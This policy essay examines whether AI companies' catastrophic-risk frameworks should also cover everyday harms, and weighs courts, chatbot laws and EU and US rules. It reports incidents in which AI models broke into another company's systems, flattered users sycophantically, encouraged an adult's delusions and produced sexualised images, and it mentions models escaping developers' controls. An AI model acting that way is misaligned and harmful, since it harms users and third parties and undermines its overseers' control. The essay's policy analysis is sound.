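OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that tracking affects launches. On 7 August, OpenAI had only preliminary results on the model's hacking skills, but it restricted work on the model because of them. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI did not delay the sycophantic update despite testers' doubts. Staff were uncertain both times, but OpenAI's rules covered only the doubts about Astra.

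Not everything that OpenAI stopped that summer can be attributed to the framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. The tracked threshold led to more specific measures. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. On 18 August, it still had a significant number of jobs on hold because they did not meet the new requirements.

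OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It initially offered the most advanced hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

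OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted this sacrifice for a danger that its framework tracks. In 2025, it had refused a smaller one when it went back to another flattering version of ChatGPT rather than lose capability gains.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. But OpenAI's leaders also had other reasons to be careful, because their models had just broken into another company and a second incident involving a model that was better at hacking could have been disastrous. The leaders make the final decision under the framework, so they must at least have accepted the slowdown. OpenAI's accounts don't mention any employee who demanded it or any executive who resisted. The case shows that a finding in a tracked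 category can lead a willing company to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence about whether staff could use such a finding to stop an unwilling one.

Not all competitors did the same, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was simply following the industry. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, so there are few other cases to compare it with.

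The comparison with April 2025 is also imperfect because the stakes were different. A company would probably take more care with a model that can break into well-defended systems than with one that flatters people, whether or not it had a framework. To isolate the framework's effect, we would need to compare two similar dangers, only one of which OpenAI tracked.

### When tracking did not help

OpenAI already had a beta version of its framework when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, a Washington Post article about the hurried testing of GPT-4o reported employees' claims that the company had "failed" the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. A rule that staff must run a test is much less useful if leaders have already fixed the launch date and there is little time to respond to the results.

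In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. An employee who agreed with the claim could have used the noncompliance clause and, if the commitments were part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, could also have gone to the attorney general.

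The success of such a complaint might depend on how people read a few ambiguous lines. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But the same entry describes the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls in terms of hacking skill "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. An employee could read the entry to mean that every model with that rating needs the safeguards, while a manager could reply that a model without much autonomy does not. The Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints, settles disagreements about whether the framework covers a release.

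Even with Astra, OpenAI was less prepared than it had planned to be. Its April 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards only for High models and leaves the standard for Critical models to be specified later. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Sixteen months later, it had a model that might be Critical and no new framework. It may have written a standard internally, but an employee who thought Astra's safeguards were inadequate had no published standard to hold the company to.

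### The dispute over adult mode

The argument over erotic conversations in ChatGPT is a test of how much influence staff can have when a harm has no tracked category. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, raised concerns about child safety, and OpenAI dismissed her within weeks, in January 2026. She and the company disagree about why.

Beiermeister was in a better position to object than most employees, but the framework did not require a report on the feature, a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or proof that the risks were low enough. OpenAI's new policy on raising concerns, which covers harms of any size and forbids retaliation, is dated the same month as her dismissal.

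California's new protection would probably not have helped her, because sexual conversations with minors are not on the state's list of catastrophic risks. She might have had a claim under the older law if she had reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal. The federal bill would have given her a better argument, based on danger to public health. In each case, a court would still have had to decide why OpenAI dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this uncertainty is a warning to everyone still at the company. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, but the argument holds even if OpenAI's account is true, because her colleagues can't verify it.

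Internal objections may have contributed to OpenAI's retreat from the feature by the end of March. Opponents of the launch could cite the age-prediction system's measured error rate of more than 10%, much as staff can cite a capability test for a tracked danger. But OpenAI had no published rule that an error rate above some level would stop the launch, so its leaders were free to decide whether the rate was too high.

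## Should frameworks be widened, or should other harms have rules of their own?

When OpenAI's leaders considered allowing erotic conversations in ChatGPT, they had no published limit on errors in estimating users' ages. A wider framework, a separate company rule or a law could have set one. Separate rules look more promising for most harms of this kind, because a catastrophic-risk framework would need extensive rewriting to cover them. But separate rules protect people only if someone can use them to stop or change a product, and companies' own rules often don't make clear whether anyone can.

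### The case for narrow frameworks

Rare disasters tend to get less attention than everyday problems. Flattery and distress generate complaints, news stories and test results every week, while a pandemic that hasn't happened generates none. A committee that handled both could spend every meeting on the harms it could see and reasonably feel that it was doing its job. Even Mowshowitz, who objected to several of OpenAI's cuts in April 2025, accepted that nuclear and radiological threats could become research categories. He considers biology by far the biggest danger in that group and thinks a company has to prioritise.

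A framework also needs something to measure. OpenAI can test whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, and require safeguards if it does. It is much harder to test before release whether a chatbot will make a lonely person more dependent, because the effect may take months to appear and varies from person to person.

If a company adds a category of harm to its framework before it has a test for that harm, staff and outsiders can hold the company to very little. For example, harmful manipulation, which European rules brought back into OpenAI's commitments, still has no tiers. Adding categories without tests could also weaken the older ones, since staff who see that one part of a framework has no consequences may take the rest less seriously.

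The measurement argument has weakened, however. Meta and the Youth AI Safety Institute have both set pass marks for behaviour, so a company could use similar tests in a framework if it stopped defining every threshold by capability.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the idea that everyday harms and catastrophes are separate subjects. Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

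Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which each of four problems makes the others harder to solve. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has damaged trust in government. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that society starts with resilience R, each disruption removes d, and society recovers r before the next one. After n disruptions, its resilience is

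R − n(d − r)

If R is 100, d is 3 and r is 2, society can survive a shock of 40 at the start, but not after 61 disruptions, when its resilience is down to 39. If r equals d, damage doesn't accumulate, however many disruptions there are. The formula leaves out the way Kasirzadeh's harms amplify one another, which would make the decline faster.

This is a good objection to OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. People might be able to remedy each disruption Kasirzadeh describes on its own, but the combined effect could still be disastrous. However, the scenario is a thought experiment with no estimate of how likely the collapse is, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms could contribute to one. Deepfakes are a more plausible contributor than a chatbot that praises bad business ideas.

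The argument also gives only limited support to widening company frameworks. The damage would come from many companies' products interacting with economies and governments, and OpenAI couldn't detect it by testing one model before release. A public body that monitored the whole industry would be better placed to notice it.

### Small failures as practice

Everyday failures can also teach a company how to prevent larger ones because, unlike pandemics, they happen often enough for engineers to test repairs. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000 and people have a million conversations a day, engineers will see about 100 cases daily and can soon tell whether a repair works.

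Some lessons from one kind of harm apply to another. OpenAI staff noticed something odd before the sycophantic update of April 2025 and again before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and both times the company carried on. If it had learned from the first case how to treat an uncertain warning, it might have handled the second warning better. This is speculative, because different people were involved and the second warning came from a security tool.

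Mowshowitz thinks defending only against threats one can describe in detail is "doomed", and he wanted OpenAI to keep long-range autonomy as a tracked category. The Hugging Face break-in only partly supports him, because hacking was already tracked and the break-in still happened.

Defenders of narrow frameworks can reply that a company doesn't need to track flattery in its framework to learn from it. It could investigate the failure elsewhere and give the results to the people who test for catastrophic risks.

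### What the Preparedness Framework demands

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories, to see how narrow the framework is. It calls for testing some risks in three categories and researching some risks in three more. The remaining 18 categories include overreliance on AI, loss of human autonomy and exposure to toxic content, which cover much of what went wrong with ChatGPT and Grok.

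They also examined how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI to act, using affordance theory, which studies how an object's features make some actions easier than others. On their scale, a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that OpenAI's framework requests tests for its tracked risks but demands none, because the chief executive controls the resources for testing and can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group.

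Counting categories makes the framework look worse than it is, because some categories are far more dangerous than others and OpenAI tests for many risks outside the framework. Coggins and colleagues list 13 kinds of test that OpenAI ran on two models in 2025, including tests for hallucination, bias and deception. If OpenAI spread the same staff evenly over 24 categories instead of three, each category would get an eighth of the attention that each of the three gets now.

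Their finding about demands also creates a problem for their recommendation that OpenAI evaluate many more risks. If the framework can't compel the chief executive to act on biological weapons, adding flattery to the risks it covers would only produce another request that the chief executive could refuse. They also recommend guaranteeing the Safety Advisory Group resources, time and independence, which would probably help staff more than extra risk categories would.

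The analysis is out of date in one respect. California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks for catastrophic risk, so some of a company's commitments have become more like legal requirements.

### Ball's case for the courts

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that anyone can list the important harms in advance. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay about the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, he points out that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and California's main AI safety bills never mention sycophancy. Legislators had passed laws against using AI to manipulate elections, although he sees very few examples of this. He also thinks researchers had better ways to measure whether a model could help make a bioweapon than to decide how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. He includes his own writing in this criticism.

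Ball therefore sees an important role for tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. Courts deal with harms that have already happened, so nobody has to predict them. He compares this to OpenAI's strategy of releasing more capable systems gradually so that society can learn from experience. Judges could likewise work out from real cases how much care a company owes its users.

This approach is least suitable for catastrophes, since no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. It is also a poor substitute for preventing a single death. Ball's argument is strongest as a reason to keep frameworks for the gravest dangers and let courts deal with harms that nobody thought to include.

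But some people had foreseen this harm. Gretchen Krueger and her colleagues at OpenAI worried about emotional dependence in 2020, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Legislators missed the problem, and some of the staff who saw it lacked the power to act on it.

Lawsuits could give safety staff more influence. Courts have consolidated a group of cases against OpenAI, and National Law Review predicts that the plaintiffs will demand internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records. A manager who ignores a written warning may have to explain why in court. But companies may respond by discouraging staff from putting warnings in writing.

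Ball himself worries about frivolous claims and suits over harms that a company couldn't reasonably have prevented, and he thinks unchecked liability could crush the American AI industry. He wants legislation to guide judges, and technical standards for how chatbots should treat children and people in distress. One reader of the essay on Hyperdimensional noted that disputes over car accidents also began in the courts, and that insurance and regulation later handled most of them.

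Another reader objected that people can care about both bioweapons and self-harm. Ball agreed that the two needn't be "rivalrous", because research on one can help with the other. That is a good answer for research, but staff still have to divide their time between the two before a launch.

### Adding a category

OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations shows what a new category could achieve. If the company's framework had tracked sexual and emotional harm to minors, staff would have had to report the age-prediction system's error rate, and the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation before the launch. Ryan Beiermeister would then have raised her objections as part of a required review, which is safer for an employee than opposing a product on her own.

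The chief executive could still have accepted the risk. OpenAI would also have had to change most of the framework to make the category fit, and the exceptions would have amounted to a second framework within it. The feature didn't depend on a more capable model, the harm would have reached children one at a time, and the company could have withdrawn the feature if it went badly.

### A parallel process

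Anthropic assesses child safety, election integrity and discrimination separately from the risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the company, the policy's thresholds in July 2026 covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company handles these other harms. Staff consider how the company's chatbot, Claude, could cause physical, psychological, economic or societal harm, or reduce people's autonomy. They also consider how likely and widespread misuse would be, but set no minimum number of victims. Outside experts in subjects such as child safety and mental health look for weaknesses in the company's policies and test them with difficult prompts. Before releasing a model, Anthropic checks how it responds to conversations about self-harm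 and child exploitation, including long ones.

This process has changed at least one product. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, tests showed the tool could help people send spam. The company added ways to detect this and disable the tool for suspicious accounts. But Anthropic calls its list of harms a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system, and the description includes no result that would automatically stop a launch. Its anonymous reporting channel is also specifically for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees with other concerns can use an emergency alert system or a general forum.

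Meta's chatbot rules are a hard test for this remedy because Meta already had a separate process, which approved romantic talk with children. Outside review is the part of Anthropic's approach most likely to have changed the result. A child-safety expert whose job was to find faults in the rules would probably have objected immediately to the passages allowing this. But Meta's own child safety leaders had objected to related plans in early 2024, and executives accepted only some of their advice, so an outsider with no power to block the rules might have done no better.

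### Behaviour rules that can block a launch

A company could instead set a limit for bad behaviour before it tests a model. If the model exceeded the limit, the company would have to fix the model or publish the reasons for making an exception and the name of the executive who approved it.

Such a rule would have mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released even though its rate of policy-breaking messages in a self-harm test had tripled. That increase would have exceeded almost any sensible limit on deterioration, so OpenAI would have had to investigate it before the release instead of afterwards. The release might still have been justified, but staff who wanted more time could have cited the rule.

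The limits need careful design, because a company that runs many tests will get some bad results by chance. If each of n independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^n

If a company runs 40 independent tests on a model that has not got worse, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%. If any significant decline could stop a launch, most models would fail, and executives would soon get used to granting exceptions. A company could avoid this by applying the rule to a few serious behaviours, counting only large declines, and repeating any test that a model fails.

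A numerical limit also can't catch a fault that nobody measures, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 model update. For such faults, the rule would have to give weight to experienced testers' objections, as OpenAI promised to do after that update. Someone outside the product team should decide whether an objection justifies a delay, since the product team has the most to lose from one.

### Chatbot laws

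Laws can bind executives who would otherwise make an exception. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. That definition probably covers ChatGPT. The law has no casualty threshold, so one injured person can sue.

In September 2026, California strengthened its protections for minors with a law named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. New York followed in October. Twelve states had passed a chatbot safety law by July, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

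| Law | Main requirements | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | A published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content; extra protections for known minors | Injured people can seek a court order and at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Time limits for minors, safety plans, independent audits, and alerts to parents about threats of self-harm | Possible liability for failing to act |
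| New York (in force from 1 January 2027) | Age checks; no features in 12 banned categories for minors, such as encouraging self-harm | Up to $25,000 per violation |

These laws treat repeated harm differently from California's catastrophic-risk law, which counts only the victims of a single incident. If a New York court treated 6,000 harmful conversations as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $150 million.

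Raine's case shows how much the details of a rule matter. SB 243 requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and ChatGPT did periodically suggest a crisis line to him. The law also requires a protocol for preventing harmful content, but sets no standard for how often the protocol must work. From July 2027, companies must report how many referrals they make, but they don't have to report how often they fail to make one when they should.

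The 2026 law would have had a better chance of helping Raine, because an alert could have informed his parents of what he had told ChatGPT. But an alert depends on the chatbot detecting the danger, and Hyperdimensional notes that Raine often told ChatGPT his questions were for a story.

New York's broad list of banned features has a different weakness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold towards teenagers who need support, while a bolder one could argue that its product isn't covered.

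The largest gap is in protection for adults. SB 243's rules on suicide protect users of every age, but most of the newer protections are for minors. Allan Brooks was an adult, and none of these three laws clearly forbids a chatbot from encouraging an adult's delusions.

### Product-liability suits

Adults can still sue under general law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how plaintiffs are applying old doctrines such as negligence and strict product liability to conversations with chatbots. Strict product liability applies only to products, so much depends on whether a chatbot is one. In the case over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, the chatbot may count as a product, according to George Mason University's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering (2026).

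Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence is a better basis for liability for general-purpose models. It is flexible enough for products with many uses, and it gives more weight to a risky activity's benefits to other people. Negligence would also make a company's internal process more important, because a court would ask whether the company had been careful. A record of unanswered staff warnings would be strong evidence that it had not been.

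Lawsuits can influence legislation too. Raine's parents asked the court to order parental controls, alerts to parents and regular independent audits, and California's 2026 law includes versions of all three. This fits Ball's view that society discovers the right rules through particular cases. But the governor signed the law 17 months after Raine died, and companies needed rules during that time.

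### European rules

The EU dealt with sexualised images by banning "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The ban is part of its AI Act and took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither xAI nor a regulator has to decide whether such images are a systemic risk for the ban to apply, and that question was what made xAI's framework such an uncertain protection. But the ban came about 11 months after Grok users flooded X with these images, and it won't help with the next unexpected abuse.

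The EU's code of practice is meant to be more adaptable. It asks companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four they must always assess. So far this has had little visible effect. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published a framework for regulators that covers those four risks, and none has added a category for public mental health. They may have considered one in unpublished documents, or decided that the risk to mental health isn't specific to the most advanced models.

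### The federal bills

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would regulate frontier AI but cover little beyond catastrophic risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, originally required assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

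The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator with that power might ask how a model treats its users, but the bill's main purpose is to control the dangers of frontier models.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if the damage was modest. It probably wouldn't help Brooks, who was a user, not a third party. A woman whom Grok undressed in a photograph would be a third party, but a user had asked Grok to do it, so xAI could argue that the action wasn't unintended. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

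Campaigners have mostly accepted this division. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and independent audits of advanced AI (ARI, 2026). They described further protections for children who use chatbots as important but separate from the minimum they expected. The signatories included Common Sense Media, whose institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk a few weeks later. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could continue to regulate the harms that Congress leaves out.
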